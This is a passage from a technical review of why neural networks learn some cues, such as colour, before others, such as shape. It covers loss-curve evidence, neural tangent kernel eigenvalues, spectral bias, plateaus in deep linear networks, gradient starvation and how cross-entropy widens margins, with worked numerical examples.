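Nam and colleagues conclude that a misleading cue does harm only if it is easier to learn than the intended one. This would be circular if it rested on the accuracies alone, because they infer which cue is easier from which one does harm. Their loss curves are better evidence. If 3s are usually red and the network learns colour first, it becomes more confident that a red 7 is a 3, so its loss on that image rises. The loss on such conflicting images did rise while the loss on ordinary images dropped quickly towards zero, and it began to fall only when the loss on ordinary images was nearly gone. When the task was to name the colour, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

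This shows fairly directly that the network learned colour before digits, and that colour was the cue that distorted its final answers. But the network also learned a good deal about digits, since it scored 50% on the unrelated test images, where a rule based only on colour would score about 10%. It learned more about digits when more of the training images had conflicts, scoring 77.63% with conflicts in 5% of them and 35.34% with conflicts in 0.5%.

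Nam and colleagues also made practical use of the order of learning. They trained one network in a way that exaggerates its early mistakes, then trained a second network with more weight on the images the first got wrong. When 1% of the training images were conflicts, this raised the score from 50.34% to 74.01%.

Two other studies tracked which cue a network used during training. Malhotra and colleagues found that their network followed the second cue throughout. Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on data where the easy feature was right 65% of the time and the hard one 90%. The network learned the easy feature first, but relied on it less as it learned the hard one. So a network doesn't always keep relying on the cue it learned first, at least when that cue is a poor predictor.

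| Study | How the researchers ranked or varied the cues | Evidence about order of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hermann and Lampinen | Decoding before training; complexity of the feature | Yes, for the lists of zeros and ones |
| Shah and colleagues | Number of cuts needed to separate the classes | None used |
| Nam and colleagues | Harm done by the misleading cue | Yes, from loss curves |
| *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* | Scale of the feature; number of pixels | None used |
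| Wolff and Wolff | Number of pixels; noise | None used |
| Malhotra and colleagues | How often shape predicted the category | Yes, from tests during training |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Colour grid and random seed | None used |

### Learned first, or already there?

Before any training, a decoder could recover the easy feature from Hermann and Lampinen's small network with about 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It couldn't recover the hard feature at all. The network then learned the easy feature first.

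"Learned first" is ambiguous because the time a network needs to learn a cue depends both on how much information about the cue it carries before training and on how quickly it improves from there. An untrained network doesn't use the easy cue, because its output weights are random. But its earlier layers already pass along the information, so training only has to adjust how the later layers use it. For the hard cue, the earlier layers must first learn to extract the relevant information.

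A cue that is more decodable before training has a head start. This might matter only because it saves learning time, which would be compatible with the speed account. But the head start might also directly influence which cue the network ends up using, for instance because more solutions based on that cue lie near a typical starting point. Learning speed would then be a side effect. Hermann and Lampinen's results fit both explanations, since the cue that was more decodable at the start was also learned first. Separating the two would require cues that are equally decodable before training but that the network learns at different speeds.

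The problem is worse for Malhotra and colleagues, because their networks had already trained on a large collection of photographs. In one version they froze 49 of the 50 layers, so only the final layer could learn, and the network still favoured the second cue when it was the more reliable one. The frozen layers must already have provided both features in some form, so the preference can't have arisen because the network built one sooner than the other. The final layer may still have been faster at learning to use one of them.

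In an appendix, Shah and colleagues describe an experiment that comes closer to separating the effect of a head start from that of learning speed. They first trained a network on 7-slab numbers only, until it classified everything correctly. Then they replaced one of the numbers it wasn't using with a linear one and continued training. This gave the slabs, which are learned more slowly, a head start over the linear feature. If a head start were enough, the network should have kept using only the slabs.

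The network kept using them, but it came to rely on the linear number too. Shah and colleagues suggest that this was possible because the loss wasn't quite zero when the second stage began, which left some gradient for learning the new feature. They also tried weaker head starts by blending the trained weights with random ones. When the trained weights made up half the blend or less, the network ended up using only the linear number.

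A head start evidently helps a slow feature, but a faster one can still overtake it. This mildly supports the speed account, since it suggests that how easily a feature is learned matters, and not only whether it is present at the start. However, the blended networks are hard to interpret. Averaging two sets of weights doesn't produce a network that has half-learned the slabs, and it may have destroyed much of what the first stage built.

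## Why are some features learned sooner than others?

In some simplified settings, researchers can derive a feature's learning time from the network and the data. The formulas show how much a head start and faster learning each contribute. The calculations are easiest for features that don't interfere with one another, so this report covers those first and competition between cues later.

### Very wide networks

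A training step on one image also changes the network's output on other images. The neural tangent kernel measures this effect as the dot product of two gradients, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), where f is the network's output. It is large when changing the same parameters moves both outputs in the same direction.

Suppose the network has one output and trains on squared error. If e is the list of its errors, one per training image, then small training steps change the errors according to

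de/dt = −ηKe

Some patterns of error shrink under this rule without changing shape. These are the eigenvectors of K, or eigenfunctions when they extend to all possible inputs. Each has an eigenvalue λ, which sets its speed:

error at time t = initial error × exp(−ηλt)

With a learning rate of 0.01, the error on a pattern with eigenvalue 10 falls to 5% of its initial size in about 30 steps, while the error on a pattern with eigenvalue 0.1 needs about 3,000. After 30 steps, 97% of the slower error remains. In very wide networks the kernel hardly changes during training, so its initial eigenvalues determine the learning times for the whole run.

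*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* derives the eigenvalues for a linear network trained on clustered data. If the cluster centres are perpendicular, the eigenvalue for cluster k is v + π‖μ‖², where π is the cluster's share of the training data, ‖μ‖ is the distance of its centre from the origin, and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose half the training images show waterbirds, and 95% of those have water in the background. Waterbirds on water then make up 47.5% of the images and waterbirds on land 2.5%. If both centres are at distance 1 from the origin and v is 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.575 and 0.125, so the network learns the larger cluster's direction 4.6 times as fast as the smaller one's.

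This explains why networks learn some shortcuts quickly when most training images contain them, but not why a network would learn colour before shape when every image has both. The distance term may help explain that order, because enlarging a cue in the input moves the cluster centres outwards, and the eigenvalue grows with the square of the distance. In a linear network, the 64-fold scaling in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* would multiply this part of the eigenvalue by 4,096.

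For nonlinear networks, the 2026 work measures how closely a set of labels aligns with the top eigenvectors of the kernel. In a pretrained ResNet-18, shortcut labels aligned better than the true labels for photographs of both birds and faces. But the researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions, so they didn't predict this result in advance. The measure also can't compare redundant cues on their own training set. If every image shows a red circle or a green square, labelling by colour and labelling by shape give identical labels and therefore the same score. Comparing the cues would require computing the kernel on images where only one cue is informative.

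### Frequency

For some data, researchers can derive the eigenvalues mathematically, and they depend on a function's frequency, or how often it rises and falls as the input changes. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the lower frequencies first, even when the highest had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. This tendency is called spectral bias.

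Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, derived how learning time scales with frequency. When the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, the eigenvalue for frequency k shrinks roughly as 1/k², so learning time should grow as k². They trained networks until the error fell to 5% of its initial value and measured exponents between 1.94 and 2.15. The same scaling held for networks with five and ten hidden layers, which the theory doesn't cover. For inputs on a sphere, the exponent was about 3.

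A year later, *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri, Galun and colleagues, 2020) extended the law to unevenly distributed training data. For inputs with d coordinates, the time to learn a function of frequency k grows roughly as kᵈ divided by the local density of the data. Doubling the frequency should therefore multiply the time by four on a circle (d = 2) and by eight on a sphere (d = 3), and a network should take longer to learn in regions with few examples.

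One illustration in the 2019 paper makes the effect look larger than the law implies. A network trained on a sum of two waves, with frequencies 4 and 14, fits the frequency-4 wave after 50 epochs but needs about 22,000 to fit the whole function. That is 440 times as long, while the eigenvalue formula gives a ratio of about 15. The illustration may have used a stricter standard for a good fit, but it is not a measurement of the law.

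Low frequency also isn't quite what a person would call simple. Basri and colleagues prove that a two-layer network without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input) can't represent odd frequencies of 3 or more, so it can learn cos(4θ) but not cos(3θ). With bias terms it can learn both, at similar speeds, so how hard a function is to learn depends partly on the network's architecture.

Frequency is harder to define for cues in images. Rahaman and colleagues added waves to the labels of handwritten digits and found that the network fitted the true labels before it fitted high-frequency noise, so the bias extends beyond sine waves on a line. But neither group measured the frequency of "is it red?" or "is it a circle?" Colour plausibly has the lower frequency, since a weighted sum of pixel values can detect it.

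### Plateaus

In a very wide network, the error falls fastest at the start. In many real training runs, the loss instead barely moves for a long time and then drops. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) explains this behaviour using deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units. These networks can only compute weighted sums of their inputs, but because the layers' weights are multiplied together, learning doesn't follow a simple exponential.

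The smallest case has one input x and two weights, with output abx. Let s be the feature's strength, meaning its covariance with the label when the input has variance 1. Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to b(s − ab), and b at a rate proportional to a(s − ab). While both weights are small, each learns slowly because the other is small. If they start equal, their product u = ab follows

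τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. The product rises slowly from near zero, then quickly, and levels off at s. Starting from u₀, it gets halfway at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

which is roughly (1/strength) × log(1/initial size). With several features, the same formula applies to each, provided that the inputs are uncorrelated and the initial weights suitably aligned.

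The initial size has a large effect on how cleanly the network separates features. Suppose one feature has strength 1 and another 0.5, and both start at the same size. This is how much of the weaker feature the network has learned by the time it has learned 99% of the stronger one:

| Setting | Weaker feature learned |
|---|---|
| Fixed kernel, one eigenvalue twice the other | 90% |
| Two-layer linear network, u₀ = 0.001 | 39% |
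| Two-layer linear network, u₀ = 0.000001 | 2% |

A twofold difference in learning speed hardly matters by the end of training with a fixed kernel, but with tiny initial weights it means the network learns one feature almost completely before it starts learning the other. If training stops as soon as the loss is low enough, small differences in speed could matter much more in networks that start with small weights.

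In the formula, a feature's strength divides its whole learning time, while a larger starting value u₀ shortens that time only logarithmically. If the stronger feature starts at u₀ = 0.001, the weaker one would have to start about 15 times larger to get halfway at the same moment. If the stronger feature starts at 0.000001, the weaker one would have to start 500 times larger. A small difference in what an untrained network represents is therefore less likely to decide which cue it learns first, at least in networks that resemble these.

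### Features with no linear correlation

Some features have zero strength in this sense. The hard feature in Hermann and Lampinen's lists was whether two entries differ, which is the simplest case of parity. If we write the entries as +1 or −1, the label is their product, x₁x₂ (or its negative). Either entry alone predicts the label only half the time, so s = 0. The formula then gives an infinite learning time, and a linear network can never learn this feature.

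A nonlinear network can, but with small weights the initial signal is very weak. Suppose a hidden unit has input weights w₁ and w₂, output weight a and a smooth activation function (the nonlinear step applied to the unit's input). If we expand the unit's output in powers of the input, the linear part is uncorrelated with the label. The quadratic part is correlated with it, but this correlation is proportional to a·w₁·w₂, a product of three small numbers. For a feature with a linear correlation, the product contains only two.

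Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, calculate the delay before a unit begins to affect the output. Let κ be the number of small weights in the first nonzero product, and ε the unit's initial size. The delay is proportional to ln(1/ε) if κ = 2, and to (ε^(2−κ) − 1)/(κ − 2) if κ is larger. Ignoring differences in signal strength, ε = 0.01 gives 4.6 for a linear feature (κ = 2), 99 for the parity of two entries (κ = 3) and about 5,000 for the parity of three (κ = 4). Making the initial weights ten times smaller increases the delay for a linear feature only to 6.9, but increases the other two to about 1,000 and 500,000.

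The type of unit also matters. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Because of the kink at zero, its response to two-entry parity already has κ = 2. The signal is still weaker than for a linear feature when there are many irrelevant inputs, but the delay before learning grows only logarithmically as the initial weights shrink.

Having many inputs can delay learning further, because the network must find the few relevant directions among many. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) divides these relevant directions into easy and hard ones. Roughly, a direction is hard if no transformation of the label correlates with it. Two-layer networks can start learning easy directions within a fixed number of steps, however many inputs there are. Montanari and Wang prove that no fixed number of steps is enough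 for the hard ones once the dataset and the number of inputs are large.

A network can learn a hard direction only after the loss surface curves downwards along it, and whether that happens depends on the amount of data. For a single unit learning the square of a hidden combination of inputs, Montanari and Wang's theory predicts that this takes about six examples per input variable, which matches their simulations. Before it finds the hidden direction, the network can lower its training loss by memorising examples. Montanari and Wang prove when the downward curve appears, but they support their claim that it starts the later learning only with simulations and a heuristic argument.

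### Means before correlations

Simple statistics of the data also come first in ordinary image classifiers. The simplest is each pixel's mean value in a class, followed by the covariances, which measure which pixels tend to be bright together. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) adjusted each pixel of an image to match its usual range of values in another class, but left the correlations between pixels mostly intact. A dog adjusted towards the goldfish class still looks like a dog. Yet between about 16 and 4,096 training steps, networks tended to assign such images to the other class, most often at around 512 steps, before they stopped doing so later in training.

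*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026) found a similar order in networks that learn to remove noise from images. For about the first 1,000 steps, the network did equally well on photographs and on artificial images that matched them only in means and covariances. After that, it did better on the photographs.

They also prove a version of this result in a simplified model. Learning pairwise statistics takes a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of inputs, while learning the fourth-order statistics they studied takes at least the cube of the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 100 examples for the pairwise statistics and at least a million for the fourth-order ones. But if the simple and complex statistics are related in the right way, the number of examples needed for the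 complex ones also becomes proportional to the number of inputs. So learning a simple feature can sometimes speed up learning a complex one.

This gives a reason for Wolnitza and Dellen's result without relying on the learning times they measured. Their pattern cue changes the mean image of each class, while their symbols mostly change which pixels light up together. A researcher who knew only this could have predicted that the network would learn the pattern first, though not how much sooner.

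### Learning one feature at a time

If all the weights start near zero, training begins close to a saddle point. According to *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025), researchers expect the network to stay near this saddle until its weights line up with a direction in which the loss falls, at which point the loss drops suddenly. The network may then approach another saddle, where it uses only what it has learned so far, and the process repeats until the network fits the data.

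Kunin and colleagues turn this picture into an algorithm for two-layer networks, which they call alternating gradient flows. It treats units with weights near zero as dormant and the rest as active. A dormant unit's utility is the average product of its output and the remaining error (the label minus the network's current output). During a plateau in the loss, each dormant unit grows slowly and turns towards directions of higher utility. The first to reach a threshold size becomes active, and the loss drops as the active units adjust together until they can't lower it any further. The algorithm then recalculates the remaining error before the next round. How soon a network learns a feature therefore depends partly on what it has already learned.

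One test of the theory used a network that adds numbers as on a 20-hour clock. The code for each number combined three waves with magnitudes of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. The theory gives a lower bound on the time needed to learn a wave, and halving the wave's magnitude makes that bound eight times longer if nothing else changes.

In that example the strongest wave also had the lowest frequency, so the order is also consistent with spectral bias. But the theory ranks the waves by magnitude alone, whereas in the experiment by Rahaman and colleagues the network learned low frequencies first even when they were much weaker. The two results are compatible because the networks differ. The clock network's units square their inputs and treat all frequencies alike, so only magnitude determines which it learns first. No single ranking of features by simplicity therefore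 predicts how fast they are learned in every network.

Depth can make the first plateau much longer. Bantzis and colleagues show that the time a ReLU network with L layers takes to leave the first saddle scales as ln(1/ε) for two layers and as ε^(2−L) for more, where ε is the initial size of the weights. They prove results only about this first escape, and it remains a conjecture that deep ReLU networks then pass through a sequence of further saddles.

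### What researchers can calculate before training

These theories make different assumptions and give different amounts of information in advance:

| Theory | Main assumptions | What it gives before training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel | Very wide network, squared error | A learning time for each eigenfunction |
| Frequency law | Fixed kernel, inputs on a circle or sphere | How learning time grows with frequency |
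| Deep linear networks | No nonlinear units, uncorrelated inputs, small balanced weights | A learning time for each feature |
| Alternating gradient flows | Two layers, very small initial weights, squared error | The order of features and approximate times |
| Easy and hard directions | Two layers with only the first trained, random Gaussian inputs | Which directions a few steps can reach, and how much data the others need |
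| Order of statistics | A heuristic argument for classifiers, a proof for one simple denoiser | An order, but usually no times |

The proofs cover fewer cases than the table might suggest. Kunin and colleagues prove that their algorithm matches gradient descent, but only for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights. They also acknowledge that real loss curves often have no visible steps. Other papers relax the assumptions about data. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that two-layer networks favour low frequencies even when the data are unevenly distributed. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) drops the usual structural assumptions, but its results no longer specify which features the network learns.

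Kernel theory can also describe ordinary networks exactly, but only with information from the training run. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* that for squared error, the equation de/dt = −ηKe holds at any width if K is updated throughout training. But changes in K depend on further details of the parameters, and changes in those depend on still more. A researcher who measures the kernel throughout a run can explain why one error shrank faster than another, but generally can't predict this from the initial kernel. Zhang and colleagues also argue that noise in training makes networks fastest at learning the functions that the most parameter settings produce. This would link speed to the volume account, but their argument relies on an idealised kind of noise.

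To test the theories on colour and shape, a study would need to use an untrained network's kernel to calculate how long each cue alone should take to learn, then compare that with the time the network actually takes. None of these studies did this, so the theories offer plausible reasons why one cue might be learned faster but haven't yet predicted the convergence times of competing visual cues.

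## Why would learning one feature keep a network from learning another?

In the calculations so far, each feature reduced its own part of the error, so the network would eventually learn the slower one too. A difference in speed therefore doesn't by itself explain why a network neglects the slower feature. Redundant features, however, all reduce the same error, so once the network gets the labels right using one of them, little error may remain from which to learn the others. How much remains depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the loss, as an example with two weights shows.

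### Two features that share one error

Suppose every label is +1 or −1. Feature 1 always equals the label and feature 2 always equals half the label, so they carry the same information but have strengths 1 and 0.5. A model multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. When the label is +1, the prediction is w₁ + 0.5w₂ and the error is r = 1 − w₁ − 0.5w₂. When the label is −1, both have the opposite sign. The loss is ½r² in either case, and training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

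In a plain linear model, the weights change at these rates:

dw₁/dt = r  and  dw₂/dt = 0.5r

If both weights start at zero, w₂ is always half of w₁. The error reaches zero when w₁ + 0.25w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.4. Feature 1 then supplies 0.8 of the prediction and feature 2 the other 0.2. The model learns one feature twice as fast as the other but still uses both.

Now let each weight be the square of a parameter, w = u², as if each feature passed through two layers with equal weights. Gradient flow changes u₁ at the rate 2u₁r and u₂ at the rate u₂r, which gives

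dw₁/dt = 4w₁r  and  dw₂/dt = 2w₂r

Each weight now grows in proportion to its current size. The logarithm of w₁ rises twice as fast as the logarithm of w₂, so at every moment

w₂/w₂(0) = √(w₁/w₁(0))

If both weights start at 0.0001, w₁ has to grow about 10,000-fold to fit the labels. In that time w₂ grows only 100-fold, to about 0.01, so feature 2 supplies 0.5 × 0.01, or about 0.5% of the prediction.

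Feature 2 alone could have fitted the labels, but w₂ would have had to reach 2, which takes a total error (r added up over time) of ln(20,000)/2, or about 4.95. Feature 1 needs a total of only ln(10,000)/4, or about 2.3, to fit the labels, and training ends when the total reaches that value.

Giving feature 2 a head start changes the result. If w₂ starts at 0.01 and w₁ still starts at 0.0001, the same relation becomes w₂ = √w₁. The error is zero when w₁ + 0.5√w₁ = 1, which gives w₁ ≈ 0.61, and feature 2 supplies the other 39%. For feature 2 to supply half, w₂ would have to start about 141 times as large as w₁.

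| Model | Initial w₁ | Initial w₂ | Share from feature 1 | Share from feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| Squared parameters | 0.1 | 0.1 | 85% | 15% |
| Squared parameters | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Squared parameters | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 61% | 39% |

All four models end with zero loss. Their final weights lie on the line w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1, which runs from using only feature 1 to using only feature 2. The loss is zero along this whole line, so training stops where the weights first reach it, rather than in one of several separate minima of the kind Wolnitza and Dellen imagined.

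We can also describe these endpoints without mentioning time. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) summarises earlier results for diagonal linear networks trained with squared loss. A network that starts with very large weights ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which here is the 80–20 split. A network that starts with tiny weights ends at the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which uses only feature 1. Speed and weight size therefore describe the same process here, and the outcome alone can't show that either is the real cause.

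### Competition needs separate pathways

Adding layers isn't enough to make one feature account for nearly all of the network's output. In a fully connected linear network with several layers and very small initial weights, every training step changes the two features' first-layer weights in the ratio 2 to 1, because the features always have that ratio in the input. The later layers receive only the two features combined, and the network still ends close to the 80–20 split. The squared parameters let one feature dominate because each feature has its own pathway, which grows faster the larger it already is.

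Multimodal networks, which take in two types of input such as images and sound, often have a separate pathway for each. Suppose the correct output is the sum of two uncorrelated inputs, A with standard deviation 1 and B with standard deviation 0.5. Each input has its own two-layer linear pathway, and both pathways start with equally small weights. At first, each pathway's weights grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to the covariance between its input and the target. These covariances are 1 for A and 0.25 for B, so B's pathway takes four times as long as A's to noticeably affect the output. Between those two times, the network uses only A, which researchers call a unimodal phase.

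If A and B have correlation ρ, the network can use A to predict part of what B contributes, which leaves less error from which to learn B. After the network has learned A, the covariance of B with the remaining error is only 0.25(1 − ρ²). With very small initial weights, the ratio of the two learning times is

t(B)/t(A) = 1 + 3/(1 − ρ²)

The ratio is 4 when the inputs are uncorrelated, about 17 when their correlation ρ is 0.9, and about 152 when ρ is 0.99. At ρ = 1 the inputs are redundant and the phase never ends.

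The phase can also become permanent when the inputs are not redundant. A network with more parameters than training examples may fit every training label from A alone, including the noise. That leaves no training error to drive learning of B, even if B would have improved predictions on new data. In multimodal linear networks and some nonlinear ones, the phase lasts longer when the two pathways join at a deeper layer.

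Pathways can also compete when they carry the same information in different ways. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies gated deep linear networks, in which switches set in advance turn pathways on or off for each input, and training changes only the weights. Because different inputs use different pathways, the whole network can compute nonlinear functions even though each pathway is linear.

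In the main task Saxe and colleagues study, a network receives each input through one of M input channels and must answer through one of M output channels. It could learn a separate pathway for each of the M² combinations, or one shared pathway for all of them. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but every combination that uses a pathway adds to that pathway's gradient. According to their equations, sharing a hidden pathway among P combinations speeds up learning by a factor of P in its middle layer and √P in its outer layers. With ten channels on each side, full sharing makes these factors 100 and 10. Saxe and colleagues call this a race and argue that the fastest-learning pathway comes to dominate.

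Here the fastest solution is the desirable one. In simulations, once training included roughly 40% of the combinations, the network also handled combinations it had never seen. The threshold was again about 40% on altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, which had 10,000 and 1,600 combinations respectively.

Saxe and colleagues also varied the size of the initial weights. Networks with large initial weights learned the trained combinations just as well but failed on new ones, because they kept separate representations for each input channel. This fits the two-weight example, where the faster feature dominates less when the weights start larger. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of speed, since a shared pathway also needs less total weight than separate ones, and a preference for small weights would predict the same result.

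### Selecting features one at a time

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, work out which feature the network selects next when the initial weights are close to zero. As in the alternating gradient flows described earlier, the network selects one feature at a time, and the selected features then adjust together. During selection, each feature has a "speed", its correlation with the remaining error, and a "distance", which depends on the initial parameters. The network selects the feature with the smallest distance divided by speed. The speeds change before the next selection, but each unselected feature keeps the progress it has made.

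For redundant features, the process ends after one selection because the first feature removes all the error. The same rule explains why a 100-fold head start nearly produced a tie in the two-weight example. On a logarithmic scale, feature 2 moves at half the speed of feature 1, but it also has half as far to go to reach 1, because it starts at 0.01 instead of 0.0001. The same head start matters less when both weights start smaller. If w₁ starts at 10⁻¹² and w₂ at 10⁻¹⁰, feature 2 ends up supplying only 0.005% of the prediction. In networks with three or more layers, though, differences in the initial parameters can still affect the distances, however small those parameters are.

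The theory doesn't imply that a network always keeps the first feature it selects. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples has four features and two training examples with targets 1 and 0:

| Feature | Value in example 1 | Value in example 2 | Initial speed | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.20 |

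With equal distances, their algorithm selects feature 1 first and raises its weight to 0.8. Some error remains because feature 1 doesn't fit both examples. The algorithm then selects feature 3, and the best fit with the signs allowed at that stage reduces the weight of feature 1 to zero. Finally, it adds feature 4 to remove the remaining error, so the result doesn't use feature 1, even though the network learned it first.

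Halving the distance for feature 1 changes this outcome, even though the algorithm already selected that feature first. Feature 3 now has less time to make progress during the first selection, so feature 4 overtakes it. Features 1 and 4 together fit both examples exactly, with weights of 1.0 and −0.71, and the network keeps feature 1. So how long the network keeps the first feature depends on what it learns next, at least when the first feature leaves some error.

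The proofs cover only squared loss, infinitely small training steps and tiny initial weights. The simulation that checks them starts with weights at a scale of 10⁻⁶⁰, far smaller than in any practical network.

### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation, the interference suspected earlier in Wolnitza and Dellen's experiment, occurs because examples that a network already classifies confidently have little effect on training with cross-entropy. Tachet des Combes and colleagues derived it for a class in which one feature appears in every example and another only in some. As the network learns the frequent feature, it becomes confident even about the examples that contain both, so it learns the rarer feature more slowly.

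The later paper *Gradient Starvation* illustrates it with points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents. A two-layer network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between the crescents, using both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, with a margin of 0.1. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, although a curved boundary would have been further from the points. Training longer didn't change this, and neither did weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), dropout or a different optimiser.

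The formal theory uses a fixed neural tangent kernel and defines features as directions in the space of parameter gradients, which needn't match anything a person would call colour or shape. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j. The main theorem is that, for two weakly coupled features of unequal strength, under cross-entropy with weight decay, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the response to the weaker one.

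This supports the speed account less than it seems to. With a fixed kernel and weight decay, the loss has a single minimum, and training ends there no matter where it starts. If a network had learned the weaker feature first, it would still finish with the same responses. The theorem shows that strong features suppress weak ones, but not that this happens because the network learns the strong ones earlier. The crescent experiment is better evidence that a network can get stuck with one feature, since it used an ordinary network and longer training didn't help.

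The same paper's experiment with coloured digits doesn't settle the question either. The network had to tell digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and colour agreed with the training label 80% or 90% of the time. Test accuracy fell to 23.7% when the link between colour and label was mostly reversed. But a quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network using only shape could reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour therefore predicted the training labels better than shape did, which could explain why the network relied on it, regardless of which feature was faster to learn.

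### The objection that training keeps widening the margin

With squared loss, the two-weight model stops learning once its prediction equals 1. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the margin (here the prediction multiplied by the label) increases, so the weights never stop growing. A linear classifier drifts towards the widest-margin solution mentioned earlier, with margin measured against the sum of the squared weights. That solution doesn't depend on the initial weights, so it needn't resemble the first one that fitted the labels.

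Suppose both models in the example have already learned to use only feature 2, with w₂ = 2, and we then train them with cross-entropy. The linear model starts with w₁ = 0, and the squared-parameter model with w₁ = 0.0001.

| Margin | Loss | Feature 2's share, linear model | Feature 2's share, squared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 100% | 99.99% |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 36% | 99.95% |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 28% | 99.9% |
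| 20 | 0.000000002 | 24% | 99.8% |

In the linear model, both weights grow in the ratio 2 to 1 and the share of feature 2 falls towards 20%. Most of the change comes early, since the model reaches a margin of 5 after about 120 units of time but takes about 390 million to reach a margin of 20. With squared loss, the share would have stayed at 100%, because the model's error was already zero.

The squared-parameter model also drifts, but too slowly to matter. Feature 1 would supply half the prediction only at a margin of 20,000, when the loss would be about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰. This is an extreme case of a result from Moroshko and colleagues, who found that diagonal networks reach some of their theoretical limits only at losses well below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A network with separate pathways and small initial weights can in practice keep relying mainly on the feature it learned first indefinitely, even though the theoretical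 limit is different.

The limit also depends on the architecture. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), fully connected linear networks converge towards the same widest-margin solution as a plain linear classifier, while diagonal ones favour solutions that use few inputs. For the two redundant features, the first solution is the 80–20 split and the second is feature 1 alone. A wide margin in the network's internal space also does not imply a wide margin between the images themselves. *Gradient Starvation* uses this to explain why its network drew a boundary so close to the crescents.

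In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the drift to explain why networks rely on shortcuts. Their inputs contain a core feature that always equals the label, a shortcut that is ten times larger than the core feature but matches the label only 90% of the time, and 298 noise values. A linear model could have used the core feature alone, but after 50,000 epochs on 1,000 examples, with a training loss of around 10⁻⁹, it still scored below 50% on data where the shortcut was usually wrong.

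Because the shortcut is larger than the core feature, it needs less weight to produce a given margin. It gives the wrong answer for about a tenth of the training examples, but the model can memorise those from their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that the widest-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature when the shortcut is large enough, the examples it gets wrong are few, and there are enough noise inputs. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples.

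So the widest margin can explain a network's reliance on a shortcut even if we ignore which feature it learned first. But the experiment doesn't rule out speed, because enlarging the shortcut also makes the model learn it faster. Puli and colleagues chose that design partly to reflect earlier evidence that networks learn shortcuts first. Someone would need to vary margin and speed separately to find out which matters more in ordinary networks.

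### Shortcuts without a widening margin

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* replies that networks can favour shortcuts even when nothing pushes the margin wider. The argument adds a penalty of (λ/2)f² to cross-entropy, where f is the network's output. This is the penalty behind spectral decoupling, a proposed remedy for gradient starvation. When λ is very large, the outputs stay close to zero, and for a label y of +1 or −1 the cross-entropy is approximately ln 2 − yf/2. Adding the penalty and completing the square gives, apart from a constant,

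(λ/2)(f − y/(2λ))²

This is squared error with smaller targets, so a linear model ends with the same decision boundary as under ordinary squared error. That boundary can still depend mainly on a shortcut.

For example, the waterbird clusters from the previous section contain 47.5% and 2.5% of the images, with a variance of 0.1. Under squared loss, the weight on a cluster's direction is π/(v + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the variance, so the common cluster gets a weight of 0.83 and the rare one 0.20. With a variance of 0.001, the weights would be nearly equal, at about 1.00 and 0.96. The imbalance comes from the spread of the data, because the model mostly limits its errors in the directions with the most examples. In a small test, a strong penalty likewise moved a two-layer ReLU network's boundary to the one it learned under squared loss.

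This result and the one from Puli and colleagues are compatible. In their data the core feature predicts the label exactly, so with more examples than inputs, the only solution under squared loss uses that feature alone. In the cluster model, no weighted sum of the inputs gives exactly the right answer everywhere, so the best fit is a compromise, and the common clusters influence it more. Controlling the margin should therefore help much more when the network has a core feature that predicts the label exactly.

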